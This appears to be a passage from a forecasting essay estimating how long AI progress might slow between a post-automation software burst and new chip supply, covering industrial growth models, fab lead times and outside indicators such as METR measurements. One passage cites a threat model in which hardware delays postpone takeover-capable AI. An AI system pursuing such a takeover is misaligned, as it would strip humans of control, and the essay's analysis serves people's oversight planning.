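The other way is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock and was twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this to between one and two years, because rapid growth would require entirely new factories and building them in weeks would be very expensive. They then shorten it to about a year, because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part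 of a robot's current price.

Growth would speed up as production became cheaper. From past trends in other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect robot numbers to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. The last stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines assemble products. Small things can reproduce quickly. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar take days or weeks as the shortest plausible doubling time. This estimate is a guess about the limits of technology, and it matters little for the first few years after a software slowdown unless AI could develop such machines in existing laboratories.

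### The growth rate of an economy that builds itself

Comparing one industry's output with its capital leaves out its suppliers. A robot factory needs steel, the steelworks needs electricity and machinery, and the machinery maker needs more steel. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) covers the whole chain, using US government tables of what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. It estimates that physical output would double roughly every year if robots and computers replaced all workers and production otherwise used the methods of 2017. Forethought credits Binder and a colleague with suggesting its comparison of factory value and output, so the similar results do not independently support each other.

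The calculation uses the Von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which an economy can keep growing if it reinvests everything it produces. For example, suppose a one-industry economy has $100 of machines that produce $100 of goods a year. It uses $30 of the goods as materials and $10 to replace worn-out machines. The remaining $60 can become new machines, so the economy grows at a rate of 0.6 a year. The doubling time is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the growth rate, or about 14 months in this case.

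With many industries, the same idea becomes a matrix equation:

(I − A − D) v = g B v

The list v gives the output of each industry. For every dollar of an industry's output, A gives the materials and services it uses up, D gives the equipment it must replace, and B gives the buildings and machines it needs. I is the identity matrix, which leaves v unchanged. The left side is the output that remains after running costs and repairs, and the right side is the investment that lets every industry grow at the rate g. Only one mix of industries satisfies the equation with every output above zero, and its g is the Von Neumann rate. That mix has far more machinery, metal and construction, and fewer consumer goods, than the present economy.

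Binder's central rate is 0.788 a year, a doubling in under 11 months. Binder assumes that a robot costs $30,000 and that plants run as intensively as they could in a national emergency. At $30 an hour, a robot working around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks, so labour costs hardly affect the result. Plant hours matter more, and at their current level the rate falls to 0.56, a doubling in about 15 months.

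Several adjustments then slow the economy down, as the table shows.

| Assumptions | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation at emergency working hours | 0.788 | 10.6 months |
| With costlier mining and energy, and construction lags | 0.59 | 14 months |
| With part of the output going to consumption | 0.32 | 26 months |

Depletion makes miners dig deeper and process poorer ore. For metals, this lowers the growth rate by only about 0.02, because mining is a minor part of the economy and aluminium can replace scarce copper in many uses. Oil is a bigger problem, because building enough capital to quadruple the economy would use up most of the remaining oil reserves. Binder therefore doubles the estimate of the capital needed for mining and fuel extraction, to allow for poorer ore and a switch to other energy sources.

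Construction lags matter more when growth is fast. At a growth rate of 0.788, resources tied up in an unfinished building for six months could otherwise have grown by nearly 50%. Binder assumes average lags of one month for equipment and six months for buildings, which are short even for ordinary factories. He thinks robot crews working around the clock could achieve them, but such crews would still be scarce in the first years of an expansion.

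The last row of the table depends on how much people choose to consume, which cannot be predicted from an input-output table. Countries in an arms race might reinvest nearly everything. Binder uses a standard economic rule for balancing present and future consumption and gets a doubling time of a little over two years.

### Starting from the economy that exists today

The yearly doubling applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy has too few machine makers and metalworks, and almost no capable robots. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2*, Binder works out how long it would take to reach that mix.

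He starts with a simple model in which investors put part of the national income into a fully automated sector that reinvests all its own output. If they invest 13% of US GDP, about the share that now goes into structures, equipment and housing, total output doubles in about five years. If they invest only 0.1%, it doubles in about twelve years. Investing 130 times less makes the doubling take only 2.4 times as long, because the automated sector's own growth soon exceeds what investors put in.

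The full model divides the economy into 71 industries and finds the fastest expansion that does not reduce anyone's current consumption. Machinery and metal production double within months because they start small. Electricity and other utilities take longest because they are already a large part of the economy and need a lot of capital. Binder uses their output as the best single measure of the economy's size. The following times assume emergency working hours and start from full automation.

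| Assumptions | Utilities double | Utilities quadruple |
|---|---|---|
| No construction lags, maximum reinvestment | 2.4 years | 3.8 years |
| Half-year lags, half of output saved | 4.3 years | 6.6 years |
| One-year lags, 30% of output saved | 6.7 years | More than 10 years |

Binder considers four to five years the most plausible range for the first doubling. Converting existing buildings and machinery would save a few months at most, because most of them are still in use and houses don't help build factories. He acknowledges that the expansion could be slower if investors and builders are slow to start, or faster if the economy has already shifted towards robots and machinery by the time of full automation.

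Electricity output would be hard to double within two years of full automation, even with almost total reinvestment, which leaves room for a second window after a software burst. But AI computing could grow long before the whole economy did, by taking a larger share of its electricity and machinery, so we can't use the doubling time of utilities to date the end of the window. Even an economy that doubled every year would not keep computing on its trend of 4.5-fold growth a year without better chips or a larger share of resources for AI.

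### Energy and robots

Which industry limits growth depends on how long each takes to produce enough to replace its own capital, including everything its suppliers use. Binder calls this the payback time in later work on energy. With present methods, it is about 40 days for oil and gas extraction, 30 for electricity generation, 18 for iron and steel, and 10 for computing. These times are close enough that no single industry determines how fast the economy can grow. If energy were free, the economy's maximum growth rate would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year.

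This calculation starts from 1.15 instead of 0.788 because it leaves out buildings and equipment that exist only to serve human workers. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* argues that today's methods are a poor guide because factories now save on labour and use equipment that lasts for decades. An automated economy would have cheap labour and strong reasons to build quickly.

Without fossil fuels, energy would limit growth much more. In an economy that ran entirely on today's solar panels, the payback time for electricity would be 1.6 years, and the overall growth rate would fall to 0.48 per year, a doubling in about 17 months. Binder then sketches a solar system designed to last one year instead of 25, with thin panels and very little protective material. It could produce the energy needed to build itself in about ten days, and energy supply could double in ten days to a month even after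 allowing for factories and transport. Such a system would use a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale, so these estimates are more useful for judging how fast energy supply could eventually grow than for predicting the first years after a software slowdown.

Denain and Rivière estimate that factories built about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. They asked how quickly output could rise if robots suddenly became useful for most manual work. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful enough for a large increase, but precision reducers are scarce. These are the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, and a basic humanoid needs six planetary and four cycloidal ones. Either supply would limit production to 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30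 times the 2025 output, even if no other industry used any reducers. More dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers per robot and lower the limit accordingly.

Unlike advanced chips, reducers do not need cleanrooms, and their makers work to tolerances of micrometres instead of nanometres. Denain and Rivière think that a surge in demand could raise production 10 to 30 times by 2030. If the surge began at the end of 2027, making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 would be clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million would be plausible. More than 15 million would take unusual luck. Building factories would take up much of the first year.

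These figures assume human engineers and leave out robots that help build other robots, so they are conservative for a world that has just had a software explosion. They are reasonably consistent with Binder's model, which has more than 20 million robots around the fourth year. A few years of production near the upper end of the Epoch range could supply that many. The need to build robot bodies looks like a delay of two or three years rather than a lasting obstacle.

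### Are leading-edge chips the real bottleneck?

Greenblatt has questioned whether Binder's model gives enough weight to chips. He suspects that leading-edge chip production could be the main limit on doubling the economy's physical capital, and that doubling it every year with current technology would be difficult. The limit might appear only after several doublings. He still expects a fairly fast industrial explosion, but thinks the effect of chips depends on whether enormous spending can make up for the long lead times in such a complex industry.

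Binder replies that chips would be only a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, even if they cost much more than he assumes. He also argues that an industry with long lead times can compensate by building more at once. He admits he has not studied chips in detail and that a bottleneck inside a larger industry may not show up in the tables.

Building more fabs at once would require far more construction than today. If chip production had to double every year and each fab took three years to build, capacity would have to grow eightfold in three years, so the industry would need seven times as much capacity under construction as in operation. At the present growth rate of 14% a year, it needs about half as much under construction as in operation. All the new fabs would also need EUV machines from the same company, whose suppliers would need new factories of their own.

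Input-output tables are bad at detecting this kind of problem because they measure what a machine costs, and an essential machine can be a small share of the total cost. Binder's estimate for the transition also uses an equipment lag of about five weeks, whereas an EUV machine takes 12 to 18 months. The short payback time he finds for computing shows that chips are cheap relative to what they produce, but a buyer can still wait years for them.

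The Samsung engineer expects very little acceleration. Even if AI did all digital office work at ten times human speed and capable humanoid robots were available, the engineer estimates that leading-edge capacity would grow only 20% to 30% faster over the next two or three years, at 17% to 18% a year instead of 14%. That would shorten its doubling time from 5.3 years to between 4.1 and 4.5 years. The engineer is fairly confident about the bottlenecks but calls the growth estimate a guess. Most fabs begun after automation would not open within that period, and the estimate assumes AI much weaker than a software explosion might produce. It is therefore better evidence for the first two or three years of a gap than for later years.

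Greenblatt and Binder may both be right, because growing an industrial economy and improving AI need different amounts of advanced hardware. Robots and machine tools can use many older kinds of chip, which fabs make without EUV machines. The AI that controls the robots needs advanced processors, but on Binder's central assumption one server with eight of them could replace more than a hundred workers. Estimates of the computing needed to match a human brain span four orders of magnitude, and at the upper end robots would also need so many chips that supply would be a serious problem. If the true figure is lower, steelworks and robot factories could start to multiply while frontier AI developers were still waiting for fabs and memory. An industrial explosion might then begin before growth in computing power again produced rapid AI progress.

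### Which waits could better engineering shorten?

AI could shorten design and planning the most. Chip designs, factory layouts, construction schedules and the search for defects are largely thinking work, and the Samsung engineer expects AI to do some of it 100 to 1,000 times as fast. The time that materials and machines take would remain. Concrete usually needs about a month to reach full strength. New equipment has to run for weeks or months before some faults appear, and a wafer can take months to pass through a fab.

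With present manufacturing methods, these minimum times add up to roughly a year, compared with two to four years now. This assumes that a fab's building goes up in six months, about as fast as the quickest car factories, and that ASML does its assembly work during that time. Installing the machines would take another three or four months, judging by the difference between the engineer's times with and without installation, and the first finished wafers would follow some months later. The estimate is optimistic, since a fab is much harder to build than a car factory, and it also assumes that suppliers have all the parts ready.

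The next limit is the number of trial runs. Defects can arise from interactions between steps hundreds of stages apart, and some appear only in volume production. If each run took three months, an AI that needed two runs instead of six would save a year. An AI that could predict defects without any runs would save more, but the engineer doubts this is possible because it would require nearly perfect simulation at the nanometre scale. A new printing method that did not need EUV machines would change the outlook completely. Nobody can say how likely a far more capable AI would be to find one, and that uncertainty affects the length of the gap more than any construction time does.

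Power stations, grid connections and ordinary factories have fewer such technical barriers, so laws and institutions account for more of their delays. Comparable factories take six to nine months at best in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Permits probably explain some of the difference, along with labour, nearby suppliers and experience. At SK Hynix's Indiana site, construction started 20 months after the US government gave final approval for subsidies in December 2024. Those 20 months were more than a third of the time between the approval and planned production.

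Emergency powers can remove many legal delays, but building an industry still takes time. Denain and Rivière looked at cases in which governments redirected whole economies. In the Second World War, yearly growth in American fighter production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold, partly because car factories switched to military production. Synthetic rubber production started from almost nothing and took four years to build up, even with huge government investment. Chips are more like rubber, because no other industry has idle factories that could make them.

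Binder expects regulation to slow an industrial explosion but not stop it, since a country that refused robots would soon fall behind one that allowed them. This argument is stronger for robots, steel and electricity, which many countries can produce, than for leading-edge chips. Even a government that approved a fab in a day would still have to order its lithography machines from ASML.

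## Working out the length of the window

Putting the software and hardware estimates on one calendar gives a rough length for the second window. Month 0 is the full automation of AI research:

window = D + L − S

The window lasts D + L − S months. S is the month in which the software burst ends, D is the month in which AI labour or AI revenue begins to drive a hardware expansion, and L is the number of further months until the first large new supply of chips. If the result is zero or less, there is no window, because the new chips arrive by the time software slows. The calculation is new but uses rounded figures from published estimates, so its results are only as reliable as those figures.

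### Three worked cases

| Case | S | D | L | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short burst, today's lead times | 12 | 0 | 36 | 0 + 36 − 12 = 24 months |
| Long burst, shortened lead times | 24 | 0 | 12 | 0 + 12 − 24 = −12, so none |
| No burst | No value | 0 | 36 | None, because nothing slows down |

In the short burst, software slows a year after full automation, well past the peak in both runs of Forethought's model at its median values. Chipmakers start expanding at once but build no faster than they do today. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, told investors that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up, according to the industry site SemiWiki. Thirty-six months is therefore at the slow end of his range for a fab's first chips and at the fast end for its full output.

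A longer burst would produce AI better at planning factories and construction. The second case assumes that this AI cuts the lead time to a year, which is close to the shortest that present manufacturing methods seem to allow for a fab. The new chips arrive in month 12, halfway through the burst, so hardware is already growing fast when software improvements start to run out.

If there is no burst, S has no value. Setting it to zero would wrongly give a window of 36 months, because there would be no slowdown for anyone to notice. Davidson and colleagues expect progress in the gradual scenario to start at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and eventually to double in months or less. The build-up would last at least the three years until the first AI-driven fabs opened, and people would get no second warning during it.

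### Which input matters most

Changing any input by one month changes the length of the window by one month, so the input with the widest range of plausible values matters most. The next table starts from the short burst and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Range in months | Window |
|---|---|---|
| S, end of the burst | 3 to 29 | 33 months down to 7 |
| D, start of the hardware expansion | −12 to 12 | 12 months up to 36 |
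| L, wait for the first large supply | 12 to 60 | 0 months up to 48 |

Much of the range for S comes from how the start of the slowdown is defined. The shorter of the two model runs gives a window of 33 months if the slowdown starts at the peak, in month 3, and 16 months if it starts when the extra speed is gone, in month 20.

D depends on what a developer does with its AI during the burst. 80,000 Hours expects AI companies to direct hundreds of millions of AI workers towards speeding up chip production, which suggests an early start to the hardware effort. Davidson and colleagues expect developers to pursue the improvements with the shortest delays first and move on as these run out. That suggests a later start, since chip design would compete with software research for the same computing power. If the hardware effort began only when software progress slowed, D would equal S and the window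 would be L.

D could also be negative. Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) reports that TSMC already had nearly 20 chipmaking and packaging facilities in development in October 2026. If AI revenue pushed such projects well above their trend a year before full automation, the window would be a year shorter.

The longest value for L uses Wei's upper figures, three years for construction and two for ramp-up. TSMC's announcements seem to imply much shorter times, but an announcement can come long after work begins. In October 2026 TSMC announced another fab in Tainan, Taiwan, with volume production planned for the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months later (张, *台积电法说会*). An L of 18 months would cut the window to six months. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* quotes Wei in April 2026 on a different Tainan fab that was due to start production in the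 first half of 2027. That was only 9 to 14 months away, which is hard to reconcile with his two to three years for construction unless work was already well under way. Both fabs are also additions to a site where TSMC already operates.

L matters most because its range is 48 months, compared with 26 for S and 24 for D. L also depends on the burst. In the second case, the burst lasts 12 months longer than in the first and lead times are 24 months shorter, so the result falls by 36 months. Because the size of the burst affects the window through both S and L, it matters more than the range for S alone suggests.

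### Hardware work during the burst

Setting D to zero lets hardware work overlap with the burst, but the sum still uses a lead time fixed on the first day. The AI would keep improving, so a fab started later might open before one started on the first day. If L(t) is the lead time in months for a project that starts in month t, the first new supply arrives at the smallest value of t + L(t).

Suppose lead times in the short-burst case fall steadily from 36 months to 12 during the burst. A fab started in month 0 opens in month 36. One started in month 6 takes 24 months and opens in month 30, and one started in month 12 takes 12 months and opens in month 24. The window therefore shrinks from 24 months to 12.

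The same correction can create a window in the long-burst case. Setting L to 12 from month 0 assumes that AI shortens construction before the burst has made it able to. If lead times instead fall steadily from 36 months to 12 over the 24-month burst, starting a fab a month later shortens its construction by a month. Every fab started during the burst therefore opens in month 36, which leaves a 12-month window after the burst ends. The window would disappear only if lead times fell faster, for example to 12 months by month 12.

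Some people expect lead times to fall much further. A commenter on Forethought's note about the industrial explosion thinks its estimates are far too slow for superintelligent AI, and another passage in the discussion describes hypothetical biological robots building ordinary factories and mines. If such methods cut the lead time to three months by the end of a 12-month burst, the first supply would arrive in month 15 and the window would last three months. Overlap can make the window very short, but the window disappears only if lead times fall sharply well before software progress slows.

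### Progress while the chips keep coming

Ordinary chip deliveries would continue during the window. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, capacity would grow 6.8-fold over a 24-month window, or by 0.8 OOMs. That is a little over a quarter of the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. A developer that quadrupled its computing capacity every year, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025, would have 16 times as much, a gain of 1.2 OOMs. The number of AI systems at work could grow even faster, since the capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in the same year.

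Software would keep improving too. In the two model runs, software doubles 26 or 35 times in the first 12 months and another 7 or 16 times in the next 24. At the pace before full automation, it would have doubled 8 times in those 24 months. Software progress in the window would be several times slower than in the burst, but it might still be about as fast as before full automation, or twice as fast.

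Those runs hold computing fixed, so they understate progress in the window. In Forethought's equations, the speed of software research is proportional to the computing available for experiments, raised to the power λ(1−α), which is 0.3 at the median values. With 6.8 times the computing, research would be 1.8 times as fast. The extra chips could also run more AI researchers, which would speed up research further. If the window starts at the peak of the burst, chip deliveries hardly change its length, but they make the slowdown shallower. If the window starts when progress returns to its old pace, chip deliveries delay the start and shorten the window.

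Deliveries may not keep growing so fast. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. It also finds signs of a further slowdown, but these are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Making more wafers would not easily offset slower chip improvement, because TSMC's production capacity has historically grown by only a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*.

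The stock of chips would keep growing even if yearly deliveries stayed flat. After a year in which the stock grows 2.6-fold, that year's chips make up 62% of it. Two more years of equal deliveries would multiply the stock by 2.2 if nobody retired old chips. Epoch AI makes the same point about flat spending in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and sees no reason to expect AI progress to stop abruptly when the growth of computing slows.

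Continuing growth also affects when the window ends, if it ends with massive compute automation as Greenblatt and Mallen define it. If production follows the trend of growing 2.5-fold a year, it will be about 16 times today's level after three years, so their threshold of ten times the trend would be about 160 times today's level. The first AI-driven fabs would fall far short of that in month 36. By this standard, the window in the first case would last well over 24 months, although growth would already be speeding up in its later part.

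### Chips and buildings that already exist

A developer could get more computing power without waiting for new chips by taking over chips that others are using. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, measured by computing power, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. If a company raised its share from one-eighth of the total to half, its computing power would quadruple, a gain of 0.6 OOMs. The burst in the first case makes about that much progress in two months.

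Such deals can be quick. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has the computing power of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A larger deal near month 12 would hide the start of the slowdown, while one in month 20 would interrupt it. Neither would end the window as Greenblatt and Mallen define it, because neither would increase chip production, and a company can take over the same chips only once.

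This reserve may soon shrink. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two leading companies go from 20% of the world's AI computing to about 80% within five years, because their computing quadruples each year while the world total triples. A developer would have much more computing left to take over if full automation came in 2027 than if it came in 2031.

Chipmakers could also convert production lines from phone chips to AI chips. When Greenblatt and Mallen wrote, AI accounted for around 15% of TSMC's leading-edge production, so there was plenty to convert. By the third quarter of 2026, high-performance computing made up 68% of the company's sales, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ…AI需要は｢減速の兆しなし｣*. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the second is a share of sales and includes some non-AI chips. But if the rest of TSMC's business switched to high-performance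 computing, that category would grow by only about half.

Companies can build data centres before they have the chips to fill them. Epoch AI finds that the record computing capacity of a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If the building and its power supply are ready, new chips can be running within one or two quarters of being sold, and the cloud company CoreWeave has cut its installation time from about three months to weeks. Because the fabs still determine when the chips arrive, building in advance mainly prevents further delays, such as a slow grid connection, that could add to L and lengthen the window.

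Completed fabs could shorten the window much more, because only the ramp-up would remain. On Wei's figures, a fab finished just before full automation would need 12 to 24 months to ramp up, which would cut a 24-month window to between 0 and 12 months. TSMC had finished building its second Arizona fab by October 2026 and planned to start high-volume production there in the third quarter of 2027. But a few such fabs could not raise world production far above trend, so they would probably bring a temporary improvement partway through the window.

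### Several short slowdowns

Better chip designs could arrive before any new fab, because existing fabs can make them. Improvements from ASML would come later, as Davidson and colleagues note, since the firm must first build new machines and chipmakers must install them. Suppose AI takes six months to design a chip with three times the computing power, and fabs take another six to deliver the first ones. These arrive in month 12, just as software progress slows, so the slowdown is mild at first. If a year's production equals the number of chips already in use, total computing power quadruples by month 24, whereas the old design would only have doubled it. Progress then slows more sharply, unless another design is ready, and stays slow until new fabs open in month 36, ending the 24-month window.

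This timetable requires AI to speed up chip design greatly. Wei has said that customers need two to three years to learn how to design a complex chip on a new manufacturing process, and one or two more to bring it into volume production, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC very nervous about AI bubble concerns despite another record setting quarter*. At that pace, designs for a new process would arrive between months 36 and 60, no earlier than the fabs. Designs for a process already in use should take less time, and these are the ones that could interrupt the window.

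Better chips could keep interrupting the slowdown for some time. Davidson and colleagues estimate that chip technology could improve about a hundredfold without a fundamentally new approach. New designs, then a better manufacturing process, then improved lithography machines could each bring a separate rise in computing power. If three such improvements arrived at equal intervals during the 24 months, they would divide the window into four slowdowns of about six months each.

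## Recognising the slowdown while it is happening

Governments and companies cannot use a second window until they know it has opened, so each month before they notice shortens the time they have to act. An AI company would see the slowdown first, in its own research records. Everyone else would have to infer it from published models and the hardware industry.

### Why a large chip expansion would be hard to hide

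Greenblatt and Mallen give the example of OpenAI selling its AI's labour to ASML and massively speeding up chip production. The whole world could see that AI was transforming a major industry. The wait for new fabs would delay takeover-capable AI. ASML and the Netherlands could also both demand a say in how AI developed, because OpenAI would depend on ASML. Having seen what AI could do, they might even push for measures against a takeover.

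ASML is the only seller of EUV machines and takes a year or more to deliver them, so a planned expansion would appear in its order book long before the extra chips existed. Longport, an investors' news feed, estimates that one gigawatt of data centres requires about 3.5 of these machines. If that means 3.5 machines working for a year, an unexpected order for 35 would suggest plans for another 10 gigawatts a year. This is a rough guide from a weak source, but it shows how much a government could learn from one supplier's orders.

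Outsiders would learn much less from some expansions. Greenblatt and Mallen do not count the conversion of fabs from phone chips to AI chips, or growth that investors fund because a demonstration impressed them. A developer could gain a lot of computing power either way without proving that its AI was transforming the economy. They do count growth funded by AI revenue, but accept that it might convince people less than AI working directly in the chip industry. They are also unsure whether production would have to rise tenfold above its trend to have these effects, or if threefold would be enough.

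The tenfold threshold would come too late to serve as an alarm. AI chip production doubles roughly every year, according to 80,000 Hours. If AI cut the doubling time to six months, production would be only twice its trend after a year and would take 3.3 years to reach ten times the trend.

### Seeing the boom but missing the slowdown

Greenblatt and Mallen give good reason to think outsiders would notice the hardware phase. But the gap begins when software progress slows, which may happen well before or well after the hardware effort becomes public.

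Suppose software progress slows 12 months after full automation, as in the short burst described earlier. If the developer starts paying for new fabs in month 0, the public will probably learn of them while software is still improving quickly. People could then use the orders to estimate roughly when the window will close, but not when it will open.

If the developer turns to hardware only once software has slowed, its hardware orders are a better sign of the slowdown, but a late one. Outsiders might hear of the orders after three months and need another six to be confident that this was more than an ordinary boom. Those nine months would be a quarter of the window if the wait for fabs were 36 months, or three-quarters if AI had cut it to 12.

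Outsiders would need those extra months because chipmakers are already building so many fabs that news of another would prove little.

### Who would see which signs

The table lists signs of a software slowdown, then signs of a hardware expansion. The delays are rough judgements based on how long it takes to complete training runs and build fabs and factories.

| Sign | Who holds the data | Likely delay | What else could cause it |
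|---|---|---|---|
| Less research output per unit of computing | The AI company | Weeks | A move to harder research questions |
| Longer time between efficiency doublings | The AI company | Months | Small experiments that miss gains in large training runs |
| Smaller gain per training run | The AI company, and later its customers | Six months or more | Smaller runs, failed runs or a safety pause |
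| More orders for chips and EUV machines | Chipmakers, ASML and their customers | Up to three months for the public | Stockpiling or investors' enthusiasm |
| More fab permits | Local authorities and builders | Months after the decision to build | Subsidies or ordinary demand |
| More requests for grid connections | Utilities | Weeks for the utility, longer for the public | Several requests for one planned site |
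| Higher robot output | Robot makers | About a year, if they need new factories | Subsidies or demand unrelated to AI |
| AI companies working for chipmakers | The companies that sign the contract | None for them, but others may never see the terms | Ordinary sales of AI services |

The best evidence of the handoff from software to hardware would be shrinking software gains combined with rising hardware orders, since no single sign identifies it. No organisation routinely sees both. The AI company knows its research results but sees only its own share of chip orders, and ASML can't tell from demand for its chipmaking machines whether algorithms are still improving.

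Even the AI company would need time to be sure that progress was slowing. In the two runs of Forethought's model, a doubling just after the peak takes only a day or so longer than the one before, which could easily be chance. A three-week doubling would be hard to dismiss, but in the model doublings do not take that long until six to nine months after the peak. Full training runs would give slower feedback, because a company needs three successive AI models to compare one gain with the next.

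### Measuring the pace in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published the most detailed outside measurement so far in November 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, using internal data on training and computing, test results for unreleased models and interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty.

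The acceleration is also uncertain. METR's plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, so progress could halve, from 2.8 times to 1.4, and still be within that range. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the estimate was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR noted that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate real progress, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because making one person faster does not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

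METR also looked for early signs of a slowdown and saw no evidence of major bottlenecks in algorithms, computing or data over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study. Outsiders cannot judge the conclusion for themselves because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi (RSI is recursive self-improvement).

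The finding surprised people who follow AI closely. According to the same post, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. If experts outside the company misjudged an acceleration this badly, they could just as easily misjudge a slowdown.

#### Public tests

METR's time horizon measures the length of task an AI can complete, judged by how long the task takes a person. In February 2026, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The upper figure is 13 times the lower, which amounts to about 15 months of progress if horizons double every four months. Comparisons between models on the same tasks should be more precise, but Lee concluded that nobody could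 tell whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

The best models could solve some of METR's hardest tasks, so the tests could not establish an upper limit on the models' abilities. In May, METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its existing tasks, and in June it said its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust. Tests that cannot reliably measure the best models could miss both a burst of progress and the slowdown after it.

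METR added much longer tasks in November. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that leading models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. But METR's researchers do not present the measurement problem as solved. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

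Being able to complete longer tasks does not help models much with work that lacks a clear right answer. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If AI research slowed because models were bad at choosing what to investigate, scores on checkable coding tasks might keep rising for some time.

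Workplace data can point the other way. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real research at OpenAI and Google is much messier than METR's tasks. Between June and October 2026, the length of internal tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data, because Anthropic has not released figures of the same detail and quality. Naam and METR could both be right, since they studied different companies and kinds of work. A government that relied on either alone would see only part of the evidence.

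#### Finding a scale that can show a slowdown

All these comparisons assume that equal steps on a scale mean equal progress. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has this property. Each degree on a thermometer represents the same difference in temperature, so its readings can show that a room is warming more slowly. An extra point on an AI test may represent a small improvement or a very large one, so a flattening curve does not prove that ability is growing more slowly.

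Efficiency measures partly avoid this problem, because halving the computing needed to reach a fixed score means the same thing each time, at least for that score. A public example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on standard hardware. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, participants have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two since May 2024, in 82 recorded steps. That is a 33-fold gain in speed, or a doubling roughly every five months.

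METR has used the contest to measure what further progress costs. It estimates that a person needs about 16 hours to achieve a one-percent speed-up, which comes to about $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then tested six AI models, each with a budget of up to $10,000, on improving a record from March 2026. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were random noise.

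If the cost of each further percent of improvement rose steeply even for much better AI researchers, that would suggest improvements were running out. But METR calls its estimate of the cost for human researchers very uncertain, and contestants working on one small model could run out of ideas while frontier research continued. A company could get more informative results by applying the same method to its own models, but those results would be much less public.

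Anthropic's count of AI-led research work, which relies on ratings by the company's own models, measures how much of the work AI does, not how fast the research advances. It would reach 100% at full automation and stay there through both the burst and the slowdown, so it would not show when the slowdown began.

Outsiders can measure hardware much better than gains in AI ability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that Epoch AI already publishes regular updates on computing, hardware efficiency, power use and training costs. Epoch's September 2026 ranking of data centres, for example, put Colossus 2 first, at about 946 megawatts. The review finds no comparable real-time indicators of rapid gains in ability. It proposes adding standard measures of AI's contribution to research, such as the share of research engineering tasks that AI agents complete.

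### Four ways to misread the signs

#### A plateau that looks like a wall

If AI progress levelled off after a burst, many people would probably conclude that the technology had reached its limits. Governments might then relax, even though the AI would keep every ability it had gained and more chips could soon improve it further.

A developer could check whether the slowdown is limited to software by training the same kind of model with more computing power. If this still brought the usual improvement, software gains would have run short but hardware could still drive progress. If it brought almost no improvement, the limit would be more general, and a hardware boom would improve AI much less. The developer would also need tests that still contain unsolved tasks, because scores flatten when models can already do nearly everything on a test.

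#### A pause or shortage that looks like a limit

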